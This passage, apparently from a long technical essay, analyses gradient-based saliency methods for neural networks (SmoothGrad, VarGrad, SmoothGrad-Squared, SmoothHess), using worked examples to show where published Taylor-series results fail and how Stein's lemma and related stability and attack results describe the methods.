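| 1 | 0.55 | 2.35 |

At σ = 1 the theorem's value is more than four times too large. Anyone can check this in a spreadsheet by generating standard normal random numbers z and taking the variance of z − 0.3z³. More than 96% of the resulting values lie between −0.71 and 0.71, so a variance of 2.35 would be surprising. Changing b to +0.3 raises the true variance to 4.15 but leaves the theorem's value at 2.35, because the sign of b has no effect on a series that contains only squares.

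The remainder cannot account for the difference. The score is a polynomial, so it meets every smoothness condition in the theorem. The fifth derivative of its slope is zero, so with l = 4 all the published bounds on the remainder are zero too.

A classical inequality provides a separate check. The variance of a function of standard Gaussian noise is at least the square of the function's average derivative and at most the average of its squared derivative. *First order covariance inequalities via Stein's method* (Ernst, Reinert and Swan, 2019) traces this result to Chernoff and gives a short proof. The derivative of the noisy slope is 1 − 0.9ε², so the bounds are 0.01 and 1.63. The exact variance, 0.55, falls between them, but 2.35 is above the upper bound, so it is impossible.

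Omitting the covariances hardly matters when the noise is small. The first-order terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on are uncorrelated, so the leading term in σ² is correct. The first error appears at σ⁴, where the series for one feature lacks the term S″S⁗σ⁴. The independence result still holds at every order, because each missing covariance multiplies two derivatives of the gradient, not the gradient itself.

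### A series that does work

Different powers of ε can be correlated, which adds cross terms to the variance. The standard remedy is to use Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other. *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) lists the first few as z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z for standard Gaussian noise z. The covariance of z and z³ is 3, but that of z and z³ − 3z is 3 − 3 = 0. When a function is written as a sum of such polynomials, its variance is a sum of squares with no cross terms. This identity is routine in theoretical computer science, where *Fooling Gaussian PTFs via Local Hyperconcentration* (2021) uses it for polynomials of many variables.

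In the example, z − 0.3z³ equals 0.1z − 0.3(z³ − 3z). The variances of z and z³ − 3z are 1 and 6, so the total variance is 0.1² × 1 + 0.3² × 6 = 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55, which agrees with direct calculation.

The coefficients in this expansion have a simple meaning. They come from derivatives averaged over the noise, where the 2018 series uses derivatives at x. For a normal variable, *An extended Stein-type covariance identity for the Pearson family* (2010) obtains an exact identity of this type by strengthening a lower bound on the variance. Applied to the slope of a score with one feature, it reads

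VarGrad(x) = σ²(average of S″)² + (σ⁴/2)(average of S‴)² + (σ⁶/6)(average of S⁗)² + …

with each average taken over the noisy copies. This has the form that Seo and colleagues were looking for, a sum of squares without the gradient. The only change is that every derivative at the input becomes an average over its neighborhood.

That change also connects VarGrad to SmoothGrad. The average of S″ over the noise is the first derivative of the SmoothGrad map, the average of S‴ is its second derivative, and so on. VarGrad therefore adds up the squared derivatives of the SmoothGrad map and leaves out the map's value, so it is large where the map changes quickly with the input.

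With many features, the first term becomes σ² times the squared length of the averaged Hessian row, which is a lower bound on the full variance. The upper bound is σ² times the average squared length of the row. The bounds are equal when curvature is constant across the neighborhood, and the simple leading term is then exact. They differ when the Hessian changes sign from copy to copy, as in the example above, where the average of S″ is 0.1 but the average of its square is 1.63.

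### Is VarGrad unrelated to the saliency map?

The 2018 paper goes from "independent of the gradient" to "not related to the saliency map" in one sentence. But the theorem establishes independence only in the sense that the value Mᵢ(x) does not appear in the formula for the variance. The two quantities can still be correlated in practice. For example, giving everyone in a town an extra $1,000 would not change the variance of incomes there, yet towns with a higher average income may well have a wider spread.

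A network with a single neuron shows how such a connection arises. Let the score be S(x) = g(w·x), where w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and g is any smooth activation function. The derivative for feature i is wᵢg′(w·x), so at every noisy copy the gradient is the same list of weights multiplied by a different number. Averaging and taking the variance give

SmoothGradᵢ = wᵢ · average of g′

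VarGradᵢ = wᵢ² · variance of g′

The average and the variance of g′ are the same for all features. Both methods therefore rank the features by the size of the weight, |wᵢ|, as the raw map does, unless one of the common factors is zero. VarGrad would also be proportional to the square of the raw map.

With g(t) = t², weights (3, −1) and σ = 0.5, the raw map at the input (1, 1) is (12, −4) and VarGrad is (90, 10). The squares of the raw entries, 144 and 16, have the same 9 to 1 ratio as the VarGrad entries. At the input (1, 3), the weighted sum is zero and the raw map is blank, but VarGrad is still (90, 10). So the overall size of the gradient does not affect VarGrad, but wherever the gradient is not zero, VarGrad has the same pattern across features as the squared gradient, and an explanation consists mostly of that pattern.

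The connection comes from the structure of the network rather than from a general rule of calculus. Adding a separate linear term c·x to the score would change the raw map but not VarGrad. In the single neuron, however, the features affect the output only through w, so w shapes both the first and second derivatives.

Deep classifiers share their weights between derivatives in a similar way. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Between its kinks, a ReLU network's class scores before the softmax are linear in the input, so all the curvature comes from the softmax. They found

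H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where p lists the class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores. The second derivatives are thus combinations of products of first derivatives.

Singla and colleagues also proved that when the predicted class has a probability close to one and there are many classes, this Hessian is nearly rank one and its main direction is nearly parallel to the gradient. A rank-one Hessian along the gradient has entries proportional to MᵢMⱼ, so the length of row i is proportional to |Mᵢ|. The leading term of VarGrad is then proportional to the square of the raw saliency map, as for the single neuron. The same holds if the score is the probability itself, since exponentiating the log-probability adds curvature only along the gradient.

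This argument concerns a limit and covers only noise too small to carry the copies across many kinks. Singla and colleagues also computed explanations with and without the Hessian term for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The two explanations were nearly the same when the network was confident but often quite different when it was not. The agreement gives limited support for the alignment, because curvature also shrinks as the probability approaches one, and a very small Hessian would barely change the explanation whichever way it pointed. The results for unconfident predictions suggest that the close connection, if it exists, does not hold for all predictions.

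How closely VarGrad follows the raw map in a trained network is thus an empirical question. One could answer it without the intractable series, by computing both maps for a few hundred images and correlating the ranks of their pixels. The 2018 paper shows the maps for a few images side by side but does not report how well they correlate.

Later papers have mostly repeated the result without separating its two meanings. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes VarGrad as "independent of the gradient", and the 2024 technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* contrasts capturing higher-order derivatives with depending on the gradient. Both statements are correct about the formula, but a reader could easily take them to mean that a VarGrad map has nothing in common with a saliency map, which nobody has shown.

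### Squares bring the gradient back

SmoothGrad-Squared, the average of the squared noisy gradients, is the first term in the definition of VarGrad. Rearranging that definition gives, for every feature,

SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

This is exact for any number of copies, provided the variance divides by n. It holds for the two invented pixels from the first section: the steady one has 4.007 = 2² + 0.007 and the erratic one has 14 = 0² + 14. The score 3x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2), with σ = 0.5 and unlimited copies, gives:

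| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw saliency map | 7 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.25 | 4 |
| VarGrad | 4.125 | 5.25 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 56.69 | 21.25 |

SmoothGrad-Squared is the sum of SmoothGrad², which depends on the gradient, and VarGrad, which depends on the Hessian. Here the gradient term dominates, and x₁ again ranks first. The gradient term will usually dominate when the noise is small, because VarGrad shrinks in proportion to σ² while SmoothGrad² approaches the square of the raw map.

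With larger noise the balance can reverse. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) noted that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared coincide if the average noisy gradient is zero. They reported that the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient for many images, and that the two methods' maps looked alike and picked out whole objects. Comparing a gradient with a squared gradient depends on the units of the score, since multiplying the score by 100 would multiply the mean gradient by 100 and the mean squared gradient by 10,000. Under the identity, the relevant comparison is between the square of the mean and the mean of the squares. Still, the two methods produced similar maps and similar benchmark results, which fits the view that VarGrad often makes up most of SmoothGrad-Squared.

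Sampling error has a small effect in the opposite direction. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies. Even if a pixel's true average gradient were zero, its average over 15 copies would not be, and the square of that average would make up about a fifteenth of SmoothGrad-Squared, with VarGrad making up the rest.

If VarGrad does dominate, it is approximately the average of the squared saliency maps of nearby inputs. This description is much simpler than a series of higher-order derivatives, and it makes VarGrad's success less puzzling. Suppose that the derivatives on an object are large but keep changing sign from one noisy copy to the next, while those on the background stay small. Signed averaging would then erase part of the object, but both VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared would keep it. Calling the fluctuations "noise" tends to hide the possibility that the sizes of the derivatives are informative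 even when their signs are erratic.

The distinction matters in practice because users may not know which method they are running. According to Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad-Squared was an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad but the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code.

### Averaging absolute values

The variant that averages the absolute values of the noisy gradients also keeps derivatives that would cancel in a signed average. For each feature, its value is at least the magnitude of the signed average and at most the square root of SmoothGrad-Squared. For the erratic pixel, the signed average is 0, the absolute average is 3.3 and the square root of SmoothGrad-Squared is 3.7. If a derivative has the same sign in every copy, the absolute average equals the magnitude of SmoothGrad. If the derivative at x is zero and the noise is small, the absolute average is about 0.8σ times the length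 of the feature's Hessian row, so it measures curvature, as VarGrad does.

Signed SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of a smoothed model. Sarpong and Commey state that the absolute version is not the gradient of any such model, since the average of absolute values differs from the absolute value of the average. This difference shows that the usual identity fails, but it does not rule out some other smoothed model whose gradient is the absolute version. A stronger argument uses the symmetry of second derivatives. If a map (A₁, A₂) is the gradient of a smooth function, then A₁ must change with x₂ at the same rate as A₂ changes with x₁.

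The score x₁x₂ fails this test. Its absolute map has the entries

A₁ = average of |x₂ + ε₂| and A₂ = average of |x₁ + ε₁|

At the input (1, 0) with σ = 0.5, A₁ does not change with x₂ to first order, because moving x₂ slightly up or down from zero has the same effect on A₁. A₂ rises with x₁ at a rate of about 0.95, because x₁ + ε₁ is positive in nearly all copies. The rates differ, so no function has this map as its gradient. The argument needs at least two features, because with only one, every continuous map is the derivative of some function, though not necessarily of a smoothed version of the original score.

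SmoothGrad-Squared fails the same test on the same score, since its entries are x₂² + σ² and x₁² + σ². Sarpong and Commey also describe VarGrad as an estimator of the gradient of a smoothed model, which is not true in general. Gaussian smoothing leaves the gradient of a linear score unchanged, but the score's VarGrad is zero.

Newer methods still drop signs, sometimes out of necessity. WassersteinGrad, which Essafouri and colleagues built as an alternative to SmoothGrad for weather forecasts, treats each noisy map as a distribution of mass and looks for the distribution closest to all of them. Mass can't be negative, so the method takes absolute values, and it rescales each map to a total of one before combining them. These steps remove both the signs and the differences in overall size between the maps, so neither the smoothed-model identity nor the series of derivatives applies to its results.

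## Where the Taylor argument breaks down

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the score has many continuous derivatives, that every noisy copy lies in one ball around the input, and that there are many copies. Using the series to describe SmoothGrad also assumes that adding terms brings it closer to the average. A typical ReLU classifier violates the smoothness condition, and the other conditions are harder to meet than they look. SmoothGrad needs none of them, because a much older formula expresses it using only the values of the score.

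### Kinks in the score

Before the softmax, a ReLU classifier is piecewise linear. Its units divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the score is linear within each one. Derivatives of order two and above do not exist on the boundaries and are zero inside the regions, so every correction in the series is zero there. The series therefore implies that noise leaves the saliency map unchanged and that the VarGrad map is blank.

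A single ReLU unit shows the error. Let S(x) = max(0, x), with input x = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2. The kink at zero is half a standard deviation away, so 31% of noisy copies fall below it, where the slope is 0. The other 69% have slope 1. SmoothGrad is 0.69, and VarGrad is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21, but the Taylor series gives 1 and 0. At x = −0.1, on the other side of the kink, the series gives 0 and 0, while the true values are 0.31 and 0.21. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the general rule that the slope of a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU is the cumulative normal distribution, which is the share of noisy copies that land above zero.

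With σ = 0.02, the kink is five standard deviations away, so fewer than one noisy copy in a million crosses it and the series is almost exact. For a piecewise linear score, Theorem 1 applies only if the ball around the input contains no kink, and then it shows only that SmoothGrad equals the raw map.

A correct formula for a whole ReLU network is not hard to write down. Let pₖ be the share of noisy copies that fall in region k, and let gₖ be the constant gradient there. Then

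SmoothGrad(x) = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃ + …

and VarGrad is the variance of the same gradients with the same weights. The raw map is one of the gₖ. The derivatives at x contain no information about the other gradients, or about how far away the boundaries are.

Seo and colleagues assume the score is taken after a squashing function such as softmax, which curves the score inside each region. The higher-order terms of the series are then nonzero, but they don't make up the difference between the raw slope and the average slope under noise. If a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), follows the ReLU unit in the example, the raw slope at 0.1 is 0.249. The first few terms of the series lower it only to 0.247, while the true average is 0.170.

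This was already known in 2018, because Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out that the score of a ReLU network is generally not even continuously differentiable. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* nevertheless repeats both conclusions of Seo and colleagues without mentioning the smoothness condition.

The smoothness condition is easier to meet today. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Among the image models it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. Both functions are smooth relatives of ReLU. ResNet101 is piecewise linear, and the Inception v3 network used for the pictures in the 2018 paper is piecewise linear up to its softmax.

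### Smooth stand-ins for the network

Seo and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their footnote on the missing derivatives, they cite several theoretical studies as saying that networks can approximate any smooth function. The argument needs the reverse, that a smooth function can approximate a given network. Such functions do exist, so the reply is worth testing.

The usual stand-in for ReLU is softplus,

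softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

where a larger β gives a sharper bend. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) uses it as an efficient approximation to a ReLU convolved with a Gaussian. With β = 100, softplus never differs from ReLU by more than 0.007. Its SmoothGrad value at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2 is 0.69, the same as for the ReLU to two decimals, so as a substitute for the network it works very well.

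The Taylor series for the noise-averaged slope of softplus breaks down near the kink. At x = 0.1, the slope without noise is 1.00. Adding the third-derivative term gives 0.99, adding the fifth-derivative term brings the total to 0.08, and adding the seventh brings it to −60. A smaller β makes the early terms more reasonable, but it also makes softplus a worse approximation to the ReLU.

The values of a function constrain its Gaussian average but not its derivatives at a point. If two scores never differ by more than c, their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most about 0.8c/σ for any feature, because SmoothGrad can be written as an average of the score multiplied by the noise. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to a score changes its value by at most 0.001 and, in the example, changes SmoothGrad by at most 0.004, but it can change the slope by 1 and the third derivative by a million.

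Many smooth approximations can match the network and its SmoothGrad map almost perfectly but have completely different higher-order derivatives. SmoothGrad does not need such an approximation, and using one does not support the claim that the map consists of the network's higher-order derivatives, since their values depend on which approximation one picks.

### A series that does not converge

The Taylor series can diverge even if the network uses smooth activations. The partial sums for the earlier sine wave swung widely before converging, but with softplus they never converge, however small the noise.

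The slope of softplus with β = 1 is the sigmoid. Statisticians often need the average of a sigmoid over Gaussian noise, because it appears in logistic models with random effects, and *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) tabulates it to six decimals. The tabulated values give the exact SmoothGrad of a softplus unit, here at x = 1.25:

| Terms included | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
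|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient only | 0.7773 | 0.7773 | 0.7773 |
| Up to the third derivative | 0.7653 | 0.7293 | 0.6693 |
| Up to the fifth | 0.7661 | 0.7422 | 0.7347 |
| Up to the seventh | 0.7661 | 0.7394 | 0.7028 |
| Up to the ninth | 0.7661 | 0.7385 | 0.6783 |
| Up to the eleventh | 0.7661 | 0.7409 | 0.8193 |
| Up to the thirteenth | 0.7661 | 0.7382 | 0.4698 |
| Exact average | 0.7661 | 0.7395 | 0.7094 |

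With σ = 0.5, two corrections give four correct decimals. With σ = 1, the sum is most accurate after three corrections, and further terms make it worse. With σ = 1.5, the sum never gets closer than 0.006 to the correct value and then moves away quickly. The terms for σ = 0.5 also grow without limit eventually, after shrinking until roughly the twentieth correction.

Each term in the series is a Taylor coefficient of the slope multiplied by a moment of the noise. For the sigmoid, these coefficients shrink by a roughly constant factor from one order to the next, but the factor between successive Gaussian moments keeps increasing. The terms therefore always grow eventually, and the series diverges.

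The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary points ±iπ, which keeps its Taylor coefficients from shrinking faster. How fast they shrink depends on the distance R from x to the nearest such point, which is about 3.4 for x = 1.25. After p corrections, the next one is roughly (2p + 1)σ²/R² times as large as the last. With a smaller σ, this factor passes 1 after more corrections, but it still passes 1 for any nonzero σ.

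The SmoothGrad series is the power-series solution of the heat equation with time set to σ²/2. Garay (2007), in *A generalisation of the Cauchy-Kovalevskaia theorem*, recounts that Sofia Kovalevskaya discovered in her thesis that this solution can diverge, using the starting function 1/(1 − z) as her example. The solution converges only if the Taylor coefficients of the starting function shrink about as fast as 1/√(n!), which is much faster than shrinking by any constant factor per term.

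The Taylor series' divergence does not affect the average itself. Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, notes that the averaged sigmoid has no closed form but obeys the heat equation, and computes it using convergent series of a different kind. The Taylor series can still be useful. Garay explains that later work showed such divergent series are asymptotic expansions of true solutions, so a fixed number of terms becomes more accurate as σ shrinks. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) uses a second-order Taylor expansion as a simple approximation to the average.

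SiLU is x times the sigmoid, so it is singular at the same imaginary inputs as the sigmoid, and its series diverges for every noise level. The series for a single GELU unit converges if the noise reaching it has a standard deviation below 1. Whole networks generally don't share this property, because attention layers and the final softmax divide by sums of exponentials that are zero for some complex inputs. The squashing function that Seo and colleagues assume is therefore enough to make the infinite series diverge, even if everything before it is linear. Their theorem still holds because it stops the series at a chosen order and adds a remainder, but the remainder can be ignored only if σ is small compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes noticeably.

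### The size of the neighborhood

Theorem 1 bounds that remainder by the largest high-order derivative in a closed ball that contains all the noisy copies. For an image, this ball is very large. If each of d features receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the typical length of the noise vector is σ√d, or about 518σ for the 268,203 features of a 299 × 299 color image.

The length also hardly varies, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, so practically every copy lies in a thin shell roughly 518σ from the original image. With the σ of 0.025 that Seo and colleagues used, the distance is about 13. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, switching 56 RGB pixels from black to white would move the image equally far.

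The Taylor expansion fails because a deep network has a great many units, and noise can push each one across a kink. Distance alone would not make it fail, since the expansion of a linear score holds at any distance. The noise has standard deviation σ along any one direction, so a unit that takes a weighted sum of pixels, with weights whose squares add up to 1, receives the same amount of noise from a large image as from a small one. But the theorem would need a ball of radius 518σ with no kinks, and in a hypothetical network with a million ReLU units, each two standard deviations from its kink, the noise would switch about 23,000 units in every copy.

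*SmoothHess*, described at the end of this section, uses the shell to choose the noise level. It recommends noise with a standard deviation σ of about r/√d per feature to describe a network at a distance r from the input. For r = 1 and an image of this size, σ would be 0.0019, less than a tenth of the value in the 2018 paper.

Some noisy copies are also not valid images, because some of their pixel values fall outside the allowed range. SmoothGrad often uses a σ of 20% of that range. At that level, half of the copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than white, but only about 1% of the copies of a mid-gray pixel leave the range. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values and proposes a sampling method that adapts to the range.

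### How many copies are enough

Both theorems replace averages over n copies with their limits. With n copies, the error in one feature of a SmoothGrad map has a variance of VarGrad divided by n. For the ReLU unit with 50 copies, this is 0.21/50, which gives a standard error of 0.065, small enough to distinguish 0.69 from the series value of 1.

Kinks that few copies cross are more dangerous, because a sample can miss them. If σ is reduced to 0.043, only 1% of copies cross zero, and a set of 50 copies misses the kink 60% of the time. The estimated VarGrad is then zero, which wrongly suggests that the map has no sampling error. The mistake is small for a unit with slope 1, but a sample can also miss a kink where the gradient changes a hundredfold.

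Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a bound for the whole map. Let G be the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere. To bring the map within a distance e of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ C (G/e)² ln(d/δ)

copies, where C is a constant that they do not specify. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many copies, while the number of features enters only through a logarithm.

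The proof limits the error in each feature to e/√d, and this step as written would need d times as many copies. The bound is still correct. The expected squared length of the total error is the sum of VarGrad over all features, divided by n, and this sum is at most G². Standard inequalities for averages of bounded vectors then give a guarantee that does not depend on d.

With 50 copies, the typical total error is therefore at most 0.14G, regardless of image size. This error is small relative to the SmoothGrad map only if the map is not much shorter than G. When the noisy gradients largely cancel, the map can be smaller than the error.

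In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies than their theory suggests, and about 100 were usually enough. But they used small networks and tables with 2, 11 and 15 features, so the result is weak evidence about how many copies images need. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) regard the limited precision of sampling as SmoothGrad's main weakness. Their alternative, SmoothDiff, breaks the expected derivative into parts along the network and targets only the nonlinear steps that make gradients erratic.

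### Stein's lemma and the best linear fit

Stein's lemma, which helped to show earlier that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed score, also gives the average without a series. Let a be a noisy copy of the input, drawn from a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation σ in every feature. The lemma states that

cov(aᵢ, S(a)) = σ² × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ at a

The average on the right is SmoothGrad, so dividing by σ² gives

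SmoothGradᵢ(x) = cov(aᵢ, S(a))/σ²

The covariance is positive if copies in which feature i is higher also tend to have higher scores. One can therefore calculate a SmoothGrad map from a network's outputs without taking any derivatives. For the ReLU unit at 0.1, the covariance is 0.0277, and dividing it by 0.04 gives 0.69, the same value we got by counting the copies.

The lemma requires the score to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, and the gradient's average size must be finite. It allows kinks, so it covers ReLU networks, but it doesn't allow jumps. For example, a step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump, so its average slope is 0, but its covariance with the input is positive. The version of the lemma that Agarwal and colleagues print requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere, which would wrongly admit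 the step function.

The SmoothGrad map is also the weight vector w of the linear function b + w·(a − x) that fits the scores of many noisy copies a with the smallest average squared error. With one feature, the best slope is the covariance of a and S(a) divided by the variance of a, as in any simple regression. When the noise is independent across features, the same rule holds for each feature separately. Each variance is σ², so the fitted weights match the covariance formula for the SmoothGrad map.

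For the ReLU unit, the fitted line has slope 0.69 and passes through 0.14 at x = 0.1, where the actual score is 0.1. The line matches neither the flat part nor the sloping part of the function, but it has the smallest average squared error of any line over the noisy copies. The fit also explains, without a Taylor series, why the Hessian is missing from SmoothGrad. Under symmetric noise, (a − x)² is uncorrelated with a − x, so the second-order term does not change the slope of the best-fitting line.

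Agarwal and colleagues used this equivalence to connect SmoothGrad to LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction without computing the network's gradients. LIME perturbs the input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. The equivalence holds for a simplified variant, C-LIME, which uses Gaussian noise, weights every perturbed copy of the input equally, keeps features continuous and doesn't restrict the number of features in the fit. Adding the usual ridge penalty of strength λ, which discourages large coefficients, multiplies the whole map by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves its pattern unchanged.

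SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree only in the limit. A linear fit to 268,203 features has no unique solution unless there are more copies than features, whereas SmoothGrad gives a usable map with 50 copies. Using the covariance formula directly avoids this restriction but is noisier. For the ReLU unit, the variance of one copy's contribution is 1.95 with function values and 0.21 with gradients, so estimating from function values takes about nine times as many copies to reach the same accuracy. The bound for C-LIME accordingly grows in proportion to d ln d, and SmoothGrad converged sooner in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues.

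SmoothGrad computes the slope of the linear function that best approximates the network across the noisy copies of the input. This holds for smooth networks, ReLU networks, and noise of any size, and it does not involve higher-order derivatives.

### A Hessian for ReLU networks

To measure how two features interact in a ReLU network, Stein's lemma can also be used to estimate the Hessian of the smoothed score S_σ, which is generally not zero. Averaging the Hessian of the original score over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad averages the gradient, gives zero because the score is piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero at practically every copy.

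In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues estimate this second Hessian by multiplying noise by gradients:

Hessian of S_σ at x = average of ε ∇S(x + ε)ᵀ / σ²

For each noisy copy, one computes the gradient and multiplies every noise value by every gradient entry to form a d × d matrix, then averages the matrices over all copies. Averaging each matrix with its transpose makes the estimate symmetric. For the single ReLU unit with x = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives 1.76, the true curvature of the smoothed ReLU, while averaging the original ReLU's second derivatives over the noisy copies gives 0.

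The gradient of a ReLU network is a step function. Because of its jumps, Stein's lemma does not apply, and the covariance does not equal the average second derivative. Torop and colleagues proved that the covariance nevertheless equals the Hessian of the smoothed score. Their proof moves the differentiation from the network to the Gaussian, as in the earlier proof that SmoothGrad is the gradient of S_σ. The covariance is computed from the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad, so one run provides both.

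The older remedy is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus and differentiate the result twice. This smooths each unit separately. The effect shows in a test where a six-layer ReLU network learned to reproduce Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the average interaction is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for every σ² from roughly 0.003 to 1, while the softplus Hessian was near 2.5 only for a narrow range of β. The test's design favors SmoothHess, because 2.5 is the right answer only if all directions count equally, as they do under a Gaussian with equal noise in every feature.

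Torop and colleagues also used the derivatives to predict how a network's output changes at random points within a given distance of an image. They tested a five-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mean squared error for the class score before the softmax:

| Prediction based on | MNIST, radius 1 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 |
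|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.067 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.00039 | 0.013 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00039 | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, radius and output that Torop and colleagues tried. Much of its advantage over the raw gradient follows mathematically from their choosing σ to match the test radius, since SmoothGrad is by construction the best linear fit over noise of that size. For a similar reason, SmoothHess supplies the best quadratic terms. The comparison with softplus is more informative, because they tried over a hundred values of β and only three of σ. In that comparison, the SmoothGrad and softplus gradients almost tied, and the gain came from the Hessian.

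On both datasets, the raw gradient's errors fall about fourfold each time the radius halves, as they would if the error in the slope were constant. The raw gradient makes no error within the image's own linear region, so even the smallest ball, with a radius of 0.25, must reach well beyond the nearest kinks, where the Taylor series at x gives no information about the function.

A further test used the same derivatives to attack the classifiers, moving each image in the direction that should most reduce the probability of the predicted class. With a step of length 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 99% of predictions survived a random change, 41% survived an attack based on the raw gradient, and 27.5% survived one based on SmoothGrad. Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad reduced survival only to 26.5%. With a step of length 1, adding SmoothHess weakened the attack, as 4.5% of predictions survived, compared with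 none for SmoothGrad alone. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over a region that large for a quadratic to help.

They also applied the method to a network that predicts lung function from recordings of a patient's breath. In one recording interrupted by coughing, the strongest interactions with the first half second were where the cough had flattened the curve. In another recording, without early coughing, the strongest interactions were later. Two recordings can only illustrate the method, but it suits such inputs better than photographs, which have many more features. The number of copies in its error bound grows in proportion to the number of features, and the size of the matrix grows with the square of the number of features. For a 299 × 299 color image, the matrix would have about 72 billion entries and need nearly 290 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

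## Stability: how much the map changes when the input changes

The Hessian of the smoothed score S_σ describes how features interact and also determines how fast a SmoothGrad map changes as the input moves. An explanation is stable if small changes to the input change the explanation only slightly. Averaging over noise gives SmoothGrad a stability guarantee that the raw map of a ReLU network lacks. For photographs, however, the guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those used in published attacks. The evidence on whether SmoothGrad resists attacks therefore comes from experiments, and their results are mixed.

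### Measuring stability

Wang and colleagues define stability as a Lipschitz condition on the map. A map M is stable with constant λ around an input x if

‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

for every x′ within a chosen distance of x, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. A smaller λ means a more stable map. If the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, the stability is global.

For a smooth score, λ comes from the Hessian H. A small step δ changes the map by about Hδ. Multiplying by H only scales or flips a step along one of its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. A step of length r therefore changes the map by at most about r times the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the earlier example, the score 3x₁ + x₁x₂² has Hessian rows (0, 4) and (4, 2) at the input (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 5.12 and −3.12. A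 step of length 0.01 changes the map (7, 4) by at most about 0.051, with the largest change along (0.62, 0.79).

VarGrad measures an average of the same quantity. Summed over all features, its leading term is σ² times the sum of the squared eigenvalues, whereas λ depends only on the largest. If one eigenvalue dominates, the worst step changes the map √d times as much as a typical random step of the same length, where d is the number of features. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a test with random noise can make a map look far more stable than it is under a deliberate attack.

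### Attacks that change the map but not the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an image in the direction that most changed its saliency map. They kept every pixel close to its original value and discarded results that changed the predicted class. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero, so they computed the direction on a copy of the network with softplus units, then checked the resulting image on the original network.

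In tests on 512 ImageNet photographs with a SqueezeNet classifier, random changes of 8 gray levels per pixel left less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000, on average, although the overall shape of the map mostly survived. This held for raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes of the same size designed to alter the map disrupted it much more. In one photograph, they shifted the highlights from a truck to a cloud above it.

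Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with the single-neuron score g(w·x). Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight's sign changes the gradient by a proportion that grows with the number of pixels. But this multiplies the whole map by a single factor, as the section on VarGrad showed. They divide each map by its total before comparing maps, so the attack on a single neuron would have no effect by their measure. A successful attack has to change the gradient's direction, which takes at least two neurons with different weights.

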